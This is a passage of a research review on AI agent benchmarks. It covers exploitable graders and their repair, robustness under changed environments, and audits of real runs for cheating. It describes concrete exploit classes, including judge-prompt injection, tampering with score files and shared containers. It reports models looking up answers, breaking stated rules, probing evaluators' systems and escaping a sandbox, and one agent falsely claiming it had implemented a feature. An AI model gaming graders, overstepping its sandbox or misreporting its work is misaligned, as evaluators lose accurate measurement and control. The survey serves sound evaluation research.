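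Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from earlier cases of reward hacking. Several involve a *container*, a software environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

| Class of flaw | Example of the design error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code | Grade outside the agent's container |
| Answers within reach | NetArena published 5,000 questions with their answers in its public code repository | Keep answers where the agent can't get them |
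| Running the agent's text as code | AgentBench's grader could treat a submitted answer as a program and run it | Read answers strictly as data, in a fixed format |
| Open to instructions aimed at the judge | WebArena pasted the reply into the judge's prompt without marking where it began and ended | Mark off the reply, and check verdicts against rules where possible |
| Weak text matching | WebArena accepted a short correct answer anywhere in a long reply | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
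| Gaps in the scoring logic | FieldWorkArena checked that the agent had sent the last message, but not what it said | Check the content, and count errors as failures |
| Trusting the agent's output | FrontierSWE read the final score from a file that the agent could write | Work out the score independently |
| Too many permissions | AgentBench gave a container administrator rights that its tasks did not need | Allow only what the task requires |

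The classes overlap and often combine. Internet access is harmless if there is nothing useful to find, but a serious flaw if the answers are online. In SWE-bench Verified, the lack of isolation lets an agent's files affect the tests, and the grader then accepts whatever results the container returns.

Wang and colleagues turned the classes into the *Agent-Eval Checklist*, which has 30 yes-or-no items in seven groups. Most items are specific, such as whether the answers are absent from the agent's file system or whether crashed tasks still count in the total. For one item, the builder runs an agent that gives only empty responses and treats any score above zero as a flaw. τ-bench and the original WebArena would both have failed this check before release. For another, reviewers go through everything the grader reads and consider what would happen if the agent controlled it.

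### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks covering programming, web use, desktop software, networks and command-line work, and it produced a working exploit for each. On nine of them, the exploit passed about 90% or more of the tasks, including all 500 in SWE-bench Verified, all 812 in WebArena and all 369 in OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, which contains several kinds of task, the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

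The audit also reported 219 separate flaws, but this number is less informative than the exploits. The flaw scan records suspected flaws without testing them, and the last stage confirms only those that the exploit uses. The number also doesn't measure the damage, because most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects the whole benchmark can do more harm than dozens that affect one task each. Missing isolation, for example, accounted for relatively few findings but tended to expose every task at once. Six of the ten exploits relied mainly on missing isolation, on a grader that trusted the agent's output, or on both.

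Five of the six researchers had already published an audit in an April 2026 blog post, *How we broke top AI agent benchmarks*. D'Oro and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents can get near-perfect scores on major benchmarks without solving any tasks. The May paper reached the same conclusion and added a public tool and an experiment on repairs. Largely the same people did both audits, so the second does not independently replicate the first. Zhu and colleagues, a different group, provide more independent support, having found exploitable grading in SWE-Lancer, τ-bench and WebArena the year before.

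Two of the ten exploits stretch the audit's own rules. On WebArena, the stand-in for the tested model also answered some of the grader's calls to its judge. A real model could do this only if the evaluator had connected the model and the judge to the same service under the agent's control. The perfect WebArena score therefore overstates what a submitted model could get, although most of the exploit did not depend on the judge. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the exploit worked out the hidden answers from public competition data, although the coding agent had been told not to download files in order to cheat. The flaw is still real, because MLE-bench gave its agents internet access and built its hidden test sets from data that anyone could download.

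A larger limit applies to all ten. BenchJack reads the grader's code before it writes an exploit, whereas an agent in an ordinary test usually sees only the task and its environment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for models to devise. A 100% exploit on SWE-bench Verified therefore does not show how much of any published score is false; that can be determined only from records of real runs.

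The exploits matter most when a process searches for higher scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that systems that improve themselves by trial and error use a grader to choose the next version. If the grader has a flaw, the process can make the system better at exploiting the flaw instead of better at the task. A benchmark that is adequate for a single test of an agent that does not look for exploits may therefore be unsafe as a training signal.

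### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the flaws could be fixed. They gave a second coding agent the exploit and the list of flaws, and told it to patch the benchmark. They then reran the original exploit and, separately, had BenchJack search for a new one.

Almost all the original exploits stopped working after the repair, but the search for new exploits gave a different result. A builder who had tested only the original exploits would have concluded that the repair was a success.

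| Benchmark | Tasks passed by first exploit | Tasks passed by new exploit after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

(The Terminal-Bench figures come from 241 tasks, although the paper's overview lists only 89.)

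The repairs mostly failed where the agent and the grader shared an environment. In FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench, the agent has administrator rights in the container that later runs the tests. The patches added checks and deleted suspicious files, but the agent could also tamper with the programs those checks relied on. NetArena's patch restricted the agent's code but still ran it inside the grader's own process. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone" and argue that the tests need to run in a separate container.

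SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are comparable because both ask agents to change existing software and use tests to grade the result. The Pro repair went further than the Verified one by moving the program that interprets the test results out of the container, making the test files read-only and cutting off the network. The new exploit then passed 23% of the tasks on Pro, against 80% on Verified. It passed none of Pro's 465 tasks outside Python projects.

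Isolating the grader doesn't protect answers that are available elsewhere. The MLE-bench repair moved the hidden answers out of the agent's container, but a new exploit did as well as the old one because the answers could still be recovered from public data.

One successful exploit doesn't reveal every weakness, so a builder shouldn't assume that the tasks it missed are safe. In AgentBench, the first exploit scored zero on the operating-system tasks. After the repair, a new exploit passed 135 tasks, all of them operating-system tasks.

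The tasks that remained exploitable on OSWorld and WebArena have faults that trivial agents reveal. OSWorld includes about 30 deliberately impossible tasks, which an agent passes by declaring that it can't do them. The patched grader required a few other actions first but not a reason, so an agent could still pass 29 tasks by idling and then giving up. On WebArena, the new exploit passed 52 tasks whose answers are short, such as a small number or "yes", by putting many possible answers into one reply. Testing with an agent that does nothing and an agent that lists many answers would have exposed both faults, and it doesn't require much knowledge of computer security.

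Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks where the first repair had more than halved the exploit's success, completing three rounds of attack and repair in total. The share of tasks that an exploit could pass fell in each round, ending below 10% on SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench and at zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits; some may still exist. The attacker and the defender both ran on the coding tool Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same things. A stronger model could find exploits that this one missed, so a builder who relies on such an audit would need to repeat it as models improve.

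A low exploit rate also doesn't show that the repaired benchmark is valid, because a grader that failed every run would have an exploit rate of zero. Some of the patches could fail honest agents. The first OSWorld patch gave an automatic zero on tasks where the grader had taken its reference answer from the agent's own machine, so no agent could pass them. Its rule about impossible tasks would also reject an honest agent that recognized at once that a task was impossible. On SWE-bench Verified, the patched grader rejected any change to certain project settings files, which a genuine repair may sometimes need to edit. After each patch, the builder therefore has to rerun the attacks and also check that the grader still accepts known correct solutions.

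## Experiments that change the environment

Changing an app's data and screens between runs makes most recorded solutions fail, but it also affects agents that read the screen and try to do the task. Researchers have kept the request the same while changing the colour theme, the stored data, the position of an object or the work already in a code repository. Scores often fell, sometimes to zero, although some of the smaller shifts were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged task.

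### How DigiWorld varies a task

D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld's 15 apps themselves, for everyday uses such as email, banking, shopping, travel and controlling devices at home. Four things can change independently:

- the task's parameters, such as the amount and the recipient, which turn the 387 templates into over 4,300 specific requests
- the stored data, with about ten databases per app, so that one user has three contacts and another has fifty
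- the visual theme, with about ten combinations of colours, fonts and spacing
- the opening screen, with about ten options, such as the home page or the settings page

Multiplying these numbers gives roughly 4.3 million combinations. Some requests don't fit some databases, and D'Oro and colleagues count over 3.2 million valid configurations.

The benchmark follows five design principles, which spell PRISM.

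| Principle | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The grader checks the app's internal data wherever possible | A judge misreads a screenshot |
| Realistic environments | Apps look and work like real products | Success in a toy app says little about real use |
| Integrity-checked configurations | A program checks every configuration before the test | Impossible or already completed tasks distort the score |
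| Sandboxed execution | The environment needs no outside services and can return to any chosen initial state | Scores drift as live websites change |
| Multifactorial variability | Several features of the environment vary independently | A memorized sequence of actions passes |

The third principle matters more as the fifth succeeds, because nobody can inspect 3.2 million configurations by hand.

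### Keeping generated tasks valid

A program that combines requests and databases at random will produce some combinations that make no sense. DigiWorld has three automatic checks against this, two of which appeared earlier in the payment example.

A *feasible* task is one whose preconditions hold. If the payment app allows only three saved addresses, an agent can't add another for a user who already has three. For each request, the program therefore lists the databases that meet its preconditions. A precondition can require a minimum number of records, a maximum number, or a value above some threshold.

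A *coherent* task refers only to things that exist. Suppose a smart-home task needs an extra lamp in the first room. The template contains a placeholder for that room, and the program replaces it with a real room from the chosen database, so the lamp goes in a room the user has. The placeholder also automatically adds the feasibility condition that the database contains at least one room.

A task is *non-trivial* if it is not already complete at the start. Running the grader on the initial database would catch trivial tasks, such as a request to switch off a lamp that is already off.

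These checks cover the relation between a request and a database. They don't establish that a person can read every screen in every theme, or that a complete solution works in each of the 3.2 million configurations. People or a scripted solution would have to try a sample of the configurations to find such faults.

### Changing one factor at a time

With so many configurations, an evaluator can compare pairs that differ in a single respect. Take the request to pay Alice $50, with the same database and the same opening screen, once in a light theme and once in a dark one. If the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 runs in the light theme and 11 of 20 in the dark theme, the success rate has shifted by 0.15. D'Oro and colleagues average the sizes of such shifts over all matched pairs:

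mean shift = (1/P) Σ |p̂(c₁) − p̂(c₂)|

where P is the number of pairs and p̂(c) is the observed success rate in configuration c. For the three leading models they tested, the mean shift was between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the model and the factor. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 0.19 for task parameters, 0.17 for stored data, 0.16 for themes and 0.14 for opening screens. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that a benchmark has to vary several factors, because each one causes substantial instability.

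The average shifts look less impressive when compared with what chance alone would produce. The formula ignores the direction of each shift, so random differences don't cancel out, and the mean shift would be above zero even if the theme had no effect. The table gives the mean shift expected when the true success rate is the same in both configurations.

| True success rate | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 20 runs each | 100 runs each |
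|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The number of runs used for each DigiWorld comparison is unclear. D'Oro and colleagues report 20 runs per configuration in their main text and three in an appendix, but their total of 7,740 runs per model works out to only 20 per template. They report success rates of 0% for about 68% of configurations and 100% for about 32%. If each configuration had been run several times, some should have had rates in between, so many may have been run only once.

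The results for individual apps also look like noise. In the e-commerce app, Claude's mean shifts for the four factors were 0.23, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.21. A new colour scheme is unlikely to disturb an agent as much as a different request. Random variation depends on the success rate and the number of runs, so it would give similar values whichever factor changed.

D'Oro and colleagues largely accept this in the appendix where they calibrate their simulations. Success rates among configurations of the same template had a standard deviation of about 0.19, almost all of which they attribute to randomness between runs. They estimate the true standard deviation at about 0.05, which would put the average real gap between two configurations at about 0.06. The estimate is rough because it assumes three runs per configuration. Templates within the same app differed far more, with a standard deviation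 of about 0.25.

DigiWorld provides good evidence that varying the environment makes replayed recordings fail, and weaker evidence that it affects the performance of leading models. A control comparison would help to separate the effect of the theme from random variation between runs. The evaluator would split the runs on one unchanged configuration into two batches, measure the mean shift between them, and see how much larger the shift is when the theme changes. Averaging the signed difference, dark minus light, would also let the random variation cancel out.

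### Other app versions, interruptions and users

With smaller models and harsher changes, the effects are far too large to be noise. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested seven agents on 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in six apps. They changed one feature at a time across all the apps. Some versions had a dark theme or a hard-to-read font. Others had long descriptions, German text, or misleading content such as a banner saying the task was already complete.

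The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% in one version to 63% in another. Each average is based on at most 45 runs, three per task, but chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. The success rates are somewhat inflated because Ullrich and colleagues left out tasks that an agent failed in every version. Differences on single tasks are based on fewer runs. When sending a message, for example, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate ranged from 20% to 75%, and GPT-4o's from 0% to 42%.

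Ullrich and colleagues also measured how much results varied within one fixed version of the apps, a baseline that the DigiWorld comparison lacks. For three of the agents, including Kimi-VL, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a version.

The hardest version differed between agents. The dark theme hurt UI-TARS, an agent that sees only screenshots, while German text and misleading content hurt Kimi-VL most. A higher screen resolution generally helped UI-TARS but made it perform markedly worse in the dark theme. A benchmark with one fixed appearance can therefore unintentionally favour one agent over another.

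Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, define 42 kinds of interface noise, such as pop-ups, delayed loading, confusing labels and incoming calls. They ran seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, three times without noise and three times with it, and counted a task as solved in each condition if at least one of the three runs succeeded. Every agent solved fewer tasks with noise, and the relative drop ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%.

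AppAgent had the largest loss, from 40.0% to 8.6% of the phone tasks, but the sample was small, and the drop was from 14 tasks to three. Another phone agent, Mobile-Agent-E, also solved 14 tasks without noise but kept nine of them, so equal scores in a clean environment didn't imply equal robustness. Noise that affected timing caused the largest average relative loss, 35%, and purely visual noise caused the smallest, 16%.

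Counting the best of three runs probably understates how much noise harms a user who gets one attempt. If an agent's chance of success per attempt fell from 80% to 50%, its pass@3 would fall only 12 percentage points, from 99% to 88%. Noise also led to riskier behaviour. For Claude's computer-use agent, the share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

Ordinary differences between users might have a similar effect, but the evidence is mixed. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled ten phone apps with content to suit ten invented users and gave six agents 120 tasks per user. The agents' combined success rate ranged from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served.

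Half of these tasks had the same target for everyone, so they give a cleaner comparison. On those, the gap between the best and worst user was 6.9 percentage points. With 360 runs per user, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 8 points even if all ten users were equally easy to serve. On tasks about a user's own content, the gap was 13.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the targets also differed, so some users may have had easier ones. A more convincing result from Park and colleagues is that all six agents completed fewer steps on screens with personal content than on screens that looked the same for everyone. The agents often opened a similar item instead of the one requested.

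### Starting from someone else's work

Coding benchmarks usually start from a repository with no earlier attempt at the task. In practice, developers often ask an agent to continue work that someone else believed was finished. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, reproduced this situation with tasks from the benchmarks DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. They had one agent attempt each task and kept the cases where it declared success but failed the hidden tests. A second agent then received the original request and the files as the first had left them, with no hint that anything was wrong.

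The request and the tests stayed the same, and only the initial state changed. These are the success rates on 90 DeepSWE tasks:

| Agent | Clean start | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Scores fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, and the order of the agents changed. The top three scores from a clean start are too close to rank reliably with 90 tasks. But GLM was 17.8 points ahead of Qwen from a clean start and 15.2 points behind it with inherited work.

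The inherited work looked nearly complete, passing 98.4% of the hidden tests in the median case, and the agents tended to trust it. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. From a clean start, the same agents passed most of those tests. In one run, Gemini inspected the inherited changes, ran the project's visible tests, changed nothing and reported that it had implemented the feature. Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*, meaning that the agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work instead of the request.

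### Robot arms and moved objects

Researchers made memorized moves fail in Atari games by randomly repeating the agent's actions. Cobbe and colleagues introduced the Procgen games in 2020. A program generates the games' levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has not trained on. Recent experiments with robot arms show how much researchers can miss when they test with a fixed arrangement.

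LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in object positions too small to notice. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects further. The success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell from above 90% to zero. A stronger model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

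The failures resembled replay. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, a model still reached for where it usually stood and tried to grasp the bottle. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movements. Unlike a replay script, these models responded to the scene, but they had learned to repeat a familiar movement when it looked roughly right.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven factors separately. Three of the models they tested had almost the same score on the standard tasks, but very different weaknesses:

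| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background texture | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

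π0's 70.4% success rate after layout changes is an average over two kinds of change, adding distracting objects and moving the target. π0 did well with distractors, but its success rate dropped significantly when the target moved. The average hides this drop, so it does not conflict with π0's zero in LIBERO-PRO.

A small drop can also occur because the agent ignores whatever was changed. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell relatively little when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but further tests showed that it had been ignoring them. When they gave it no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually fetched the old one, and its success rate dropped to nearly zero. Evaluators therefore need to test some changes that should alter the agent's behaviour as well as changes that should not.

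Newer models do much better, but unevenly. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of all LIBERO-Plus cases and in 96.2% of those that changed the arm's starting position, but in only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model with no extra training for the variations scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% across 10,030 variants. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, far above its 38% in the LIBERO-PRO test with moved objects. That paper's own model came fourth of fourteen overall even though it succeeded only 9.8% of the time with a moved camera. Results for each factor are more informative than a single robustness score, which can hide such weaknesses just as a single benchmark score can.

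### Are purpose-built apps realistic?

Researchers can most easily vary apps they write themselves, but agents may behave differently in real products. D'Oro and colleagues rate OpenApps as only partly realistic because its apps are purpose-built rather than copies of real ones. They rate DigiWorld as fully realistic, although they describe its apps as purpose-built too. They justify this by arguing that each one is a complete Android app that reproduces the appearance and complexity of commercial products. They also point out that live services, the obvious alternative, change without warning and don't allow exact resets.

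Ullrich and colleagues concede that their tasks are simple and don't necessarily represent real work, and that they gave up some realism for speed. Copies of full websites, like those in WebArena, can need over 100 gigabytes of memory per site, whereas one instance of OpenApps needs less than ten megabytes. They argue that an agent that struggles with a simple to-do list in a new theme is unlikely to be reliable in a more complicated app. This supports using such tests to find weaknesses, but a high score in a simple app is much weaker evidence of how well an agent will work in real use.

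An environment's realism depends on its contents as well as its software. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records and wrote eight tasks based on real events there. In one condition, the agent could see everything the relevant employee could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. In the other, it received only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine.

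Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with the full set. The difference of 8.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 15.6, so its size is uncertain, but its cause is clearer. Experts had done part of the task by selecting the files, and agents given the full set found the evidence they needed less often. When agents did find it, they did about equally well in both conditions (82.7% with the selected files and 84.2% with the full set).

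Hua and Lian also found that swapping one expert's selection for another's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average. Like DigiWorld's mean shift, this figure ignores whether the change was up or down. Each selection had only six runs per task, and chance would produce a shift of about the same size if every graded criterion were an independent trial. The choice of expert may matter, but this experiment can't show how much.

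### Does variation make the task harder?

Finding Alice among fifty contacts is harder than finding her among three, so if an agent's score falls after contacts are added, the cause may be the extra difficulty rather than dependence on a familiar screen. *RoboSeed* gives this warning about LIBERO-Plus, whose categories of change differ in severity. A lower score for camera changes than for lighting changes therefore doesn't prove that models are inherently worse at handling camera changes.

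D'Oro and colleagues reply that they want to measure an agent's expected performance across realistic conditions. Users do have long contact lists, so hard configurations belong in the average as long as they are feasible. This is a good answer for a benchmark that estimates average success, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why a score fell or whether an agent has memorized the original version.

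Other experiments address the problem more directly. Wu and colleagues found that people could complete every task in a sample of the noisy tasks within the agents' ten-step limit. The noise therefore didn't make those tasks impossible, though it may have made them somewhat harder. In the DeepSWE experiment, an agent could always discard the inherited changes and start again from the clean repository, but none did. Any solution possible from the clean repository was therefore still available, so much of the loss must come from how the agents responded to the inherited work.

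Some changes make a task easier. In the pharmaceutical company, agents did better on one of the eight tasks with the full set of files than with either expert's selection, perhaps because the experts had left out records that helped explain the evidence. Testing people on the original and changed versions would show which changes make a task harder for everyone and which make it harder mainly for agents.

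### What variation costs

DigiWorld uses 7,740 runs per model, compared with 387 if it ran each template once. D'Oro and colleagues accept that this is substantially more expensive, but argue that a cheaper evaluation isn't worth the savings if it measures the wrong thing. Evaluators can sample configurations at random instead of testing all 3.2 million, and the runs take a few hours with enough machines working in parallel.

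Much of this cost comes from repeated runs, which a fixed benchmark also needs. Twenty runs cost about the same on twenty configurations as on one. The extra cost is mainly for building and checking the variations, and it differs greatly between methods. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 on one company and eight tasks, including about $13,000 for experts' time. Li and colleagues reused two existing benchmarks, with their original tests, instead of building new environments. They collected the failed attempts of inexpensive open models, and two reviewers checked each attempt before it became a new initial state.

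## What audits of real test runs found

Auditors' exploit scripts can show how an agent could cheat on a benchmark, but not how often ordinary models try to. To measure that, researchers read the logs of real runs, which record the agent's commands and their results. On one set of security tasks, published estimates of cheating range from 0.3% of runs to 37% of passing runs. Differences in the agents' tools, the prompt and the auditors' definition of cheating probably explain much of that range.

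### Twenty-two models on 23 security tasks

The 37% comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode. The researchers tested 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program, or analyse files, to find a secret string called the *flag*. The grader checks only the flag, and many contestants have published their solutions online.

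Every agent used the same scaffold, with tools for running code, searching the web and opening pages. It had up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per task. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts:

- The baseline prompt contained no instruction about cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the answer online or in the test's own files.
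- The severe prompt listed prohibited actions, warned that the run was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

This gave 1,518 runs, and the researchers audited all of them. They excluded 23 runs from the results because one model, Grok 4.20, mostly stopped without trying anything under the standard prompt.

The audit had four stages. First, a language model read each log to check whether the agent had searched for published solutions or tried to find the flag in the test's infrastructure. General research on hacking techniques didn't count as cheating. The model tended to miss signs of cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111, so a program then searched every log for suspicious patterns. The model reconsidered the cases where its results and the program's disagreed, and a person settled the rest.

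| Prompt | Runs passed | Passed with no sign of cheating | Share of passes with cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Under the baseline prompt, 78 of 210 passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, didn't pass any tasks.

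### How much of the score was false?

Kouremetis and colleagues argue that evaluators should report both the share of runs passed in total (41.5%) and the share passed without cheating (26.1%). But the second figure probably underestimates what the models could do without cheating, because a model that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, passed 19 tasks under the baseline prompt but cheated on 11 of them, leaving eight honest solutions. Under the standard prompt it passed 20 with no sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 went from two honest solutions to nine, so the paper's figure of a fivefold inflation from cheating is a poor measure of its ability. Across all the models, honest solutions rose to about 35% once the prompt prohibited cheating. On that evidence, the baseline score overstated honest ability by roughly six percentage points instead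 of fifteen.

The 37.1% also includes passes that may not have depended on cheating, because the auditors counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, whether or not the agent found a solution that way.

One could also object that the researchers had given the baseline agents a search tool and nobody had told them not to search. NIST's *Background*, from the US standards agency, argues that the evaluator's intention is what matters for measurement. If a puzzle is supposed to measure hacking skill, a downloaded answer spoils the measurement whether or not the model broke a rule. It also puts models that do the task as intended at a disadvantage. These are good reasons to exclude such passes from a score, but they don't show that the model knowingly did anything wrong.

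Telling models not to cheat took little effort and cut the number of runs with a cheating attempt from 167 under the baseline prompt to 43 under the severe one. The share of honest solutions also rose. Even under the severe prompt, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Searches for answers fell from 161 runs to 25, but attempts to find the flag in the test's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

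Results for single models are much less certain, because each model tried each task only once per prompt. Even where no cheating occurred, the outcome of a task changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting differences of four tasks or fewer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the company's shorter account, says the prompts backfired on four models, but the full paper treats those increases in cheating as indistinguishable from chance.

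### Why other audits found far less

Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their result with two earlier audits of Cybench runs. One came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs succeeded through cheating. In the other audit, from April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) relied on published solutions or on overwriting tests.

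Part of the gap arises because CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, while Dreadnode's 37.1% baseline figure is a share of passes. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's figure would be 78 out of 506, or 15.4%. That is still about fifty times CAISI's rate, so other differences must matter more.

**Internet access.** Dreadnode's agents had a ready-made search tool, and 96% of the baseline runs in which they cheated involved web search. The agents in CAISI's logs could also get online, but CAISI describes them doing so by writing commands and code.

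CAISI reviewed old logs from models released in 2024 and 2025 and found four successful cheats on Cybench. Three were by GPT-5 and one was by o3, both among the most capable models in the set.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompts in other evaluations may already have included instructions not to cheat. Their own severe prompt lowered the share of passes with cheating to 5.9%, close to the 3.4% that Stein and colleagues found.

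CAISI counted cheating only when it produced a solution. Failed attempts were far more common. For example, every model in its Cybench logs tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. Stein and colleagues also looked only at successful runs, and they didn't count a run as cheating because of a suspicious search term alone.

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI had three language models score each log against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. It reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10, and people checked every successful one. This guards against false accusations but can miss real cases. Dreadnode's pattern search, by contrast, was designed to miss as few cases as possible.

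The audits used different tasks. Dreadnode used only medium-difficulty puzzles, whereas CAISI used 40 tasks. Rates differ greatly between benchmarks even with the same auditor. CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, but in 4.8% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite rates from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early report by the independent evaluation group METR, as 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering.

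The Dreadnode experiment varied only the prompt and the model, so it can't show how much each of the other differences contributes. But a third audit, published in the same month, fits the idea that stated rules matter. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers security tasks with an explicit scope and rules. All five models it tested sometimes attempted to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study by 茄子 (2026). Those rates are close to the 8.5% and 18.6% that Dreadnode found under its two prompts against cheating.

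| Audit of security tasks | Rate | Share of | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | at least 0.3% | all runs | Cheating that produced a solution |
| Stein and colleagues | 3.4% | passes | Use of a published solution, or overwritten tests |
| AISI | 7.8% to 14.1% | all runs | Any detected attempt to go beyond the task's scope or rules |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | 33.0% | all runs | Any attempt, including a search that named the puzzle |

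An attempt that fails to raise the score can still do harm. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, but the agent kept trying. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

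### Counting only clear attempts

A much stricter definition gives a much lower rate. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Each model attempted every task eight times, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt. The researchers then audited all 2,912 runs.

They counted an *exploit attempt* only if the agent acted to raise its score without doing the intended engineering work and its commands made that purpose clear. An agent's written reasoning could support a finding but was never required, because some models write down much more of their reasoning than others. Attempts that failed, or that the agent later undid, still counted. Language models read every run, and people checked each finding.

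The audit found exploit attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Ten were in a task that asked for a program to turn technical drawings into 3D models. The agents instead submitted programs that returned stored examples, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind of exploit. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any points. Setting those scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 percentage points and didn't change the ranking.

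This 1.3% can't be compared directly with Dreadnode's 33%, because Cole and colleagues recorded searches for the benchmark's solutions separately, and such searches made up nearly all of Dreadnode's baseline cases. Cole and colleagues also left out 11 borderline cases, which they published so that others can apply a different definition.

Cheating was unlikely to succeed in this environment. The grader ran separately from the agent's workspace, with its own clean copy of the checking code. Agents could search only a stored copy of the web from before the benchmark's release, so there were no solutions to find. These precautions help explain why so few attempts to cheat succeeded, but they may not explain the small number of agents that tried.

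### Tests that contain shortcuts on purpose

Some researchers directly measure models' tendency to cheat by giving them tasks that can be solved either honestly or with a shortcut. The results describe how models respond to those shortcuts, so they are not estimates of how much cheating inflates scores on other benchmarks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. Agents could take shortcuts, such as finding a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention or inventing the results of a required step. A grader outside the agent's environment checked whether the task was done, and a separate check used fixed rules to find shortcuts in the run's log, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

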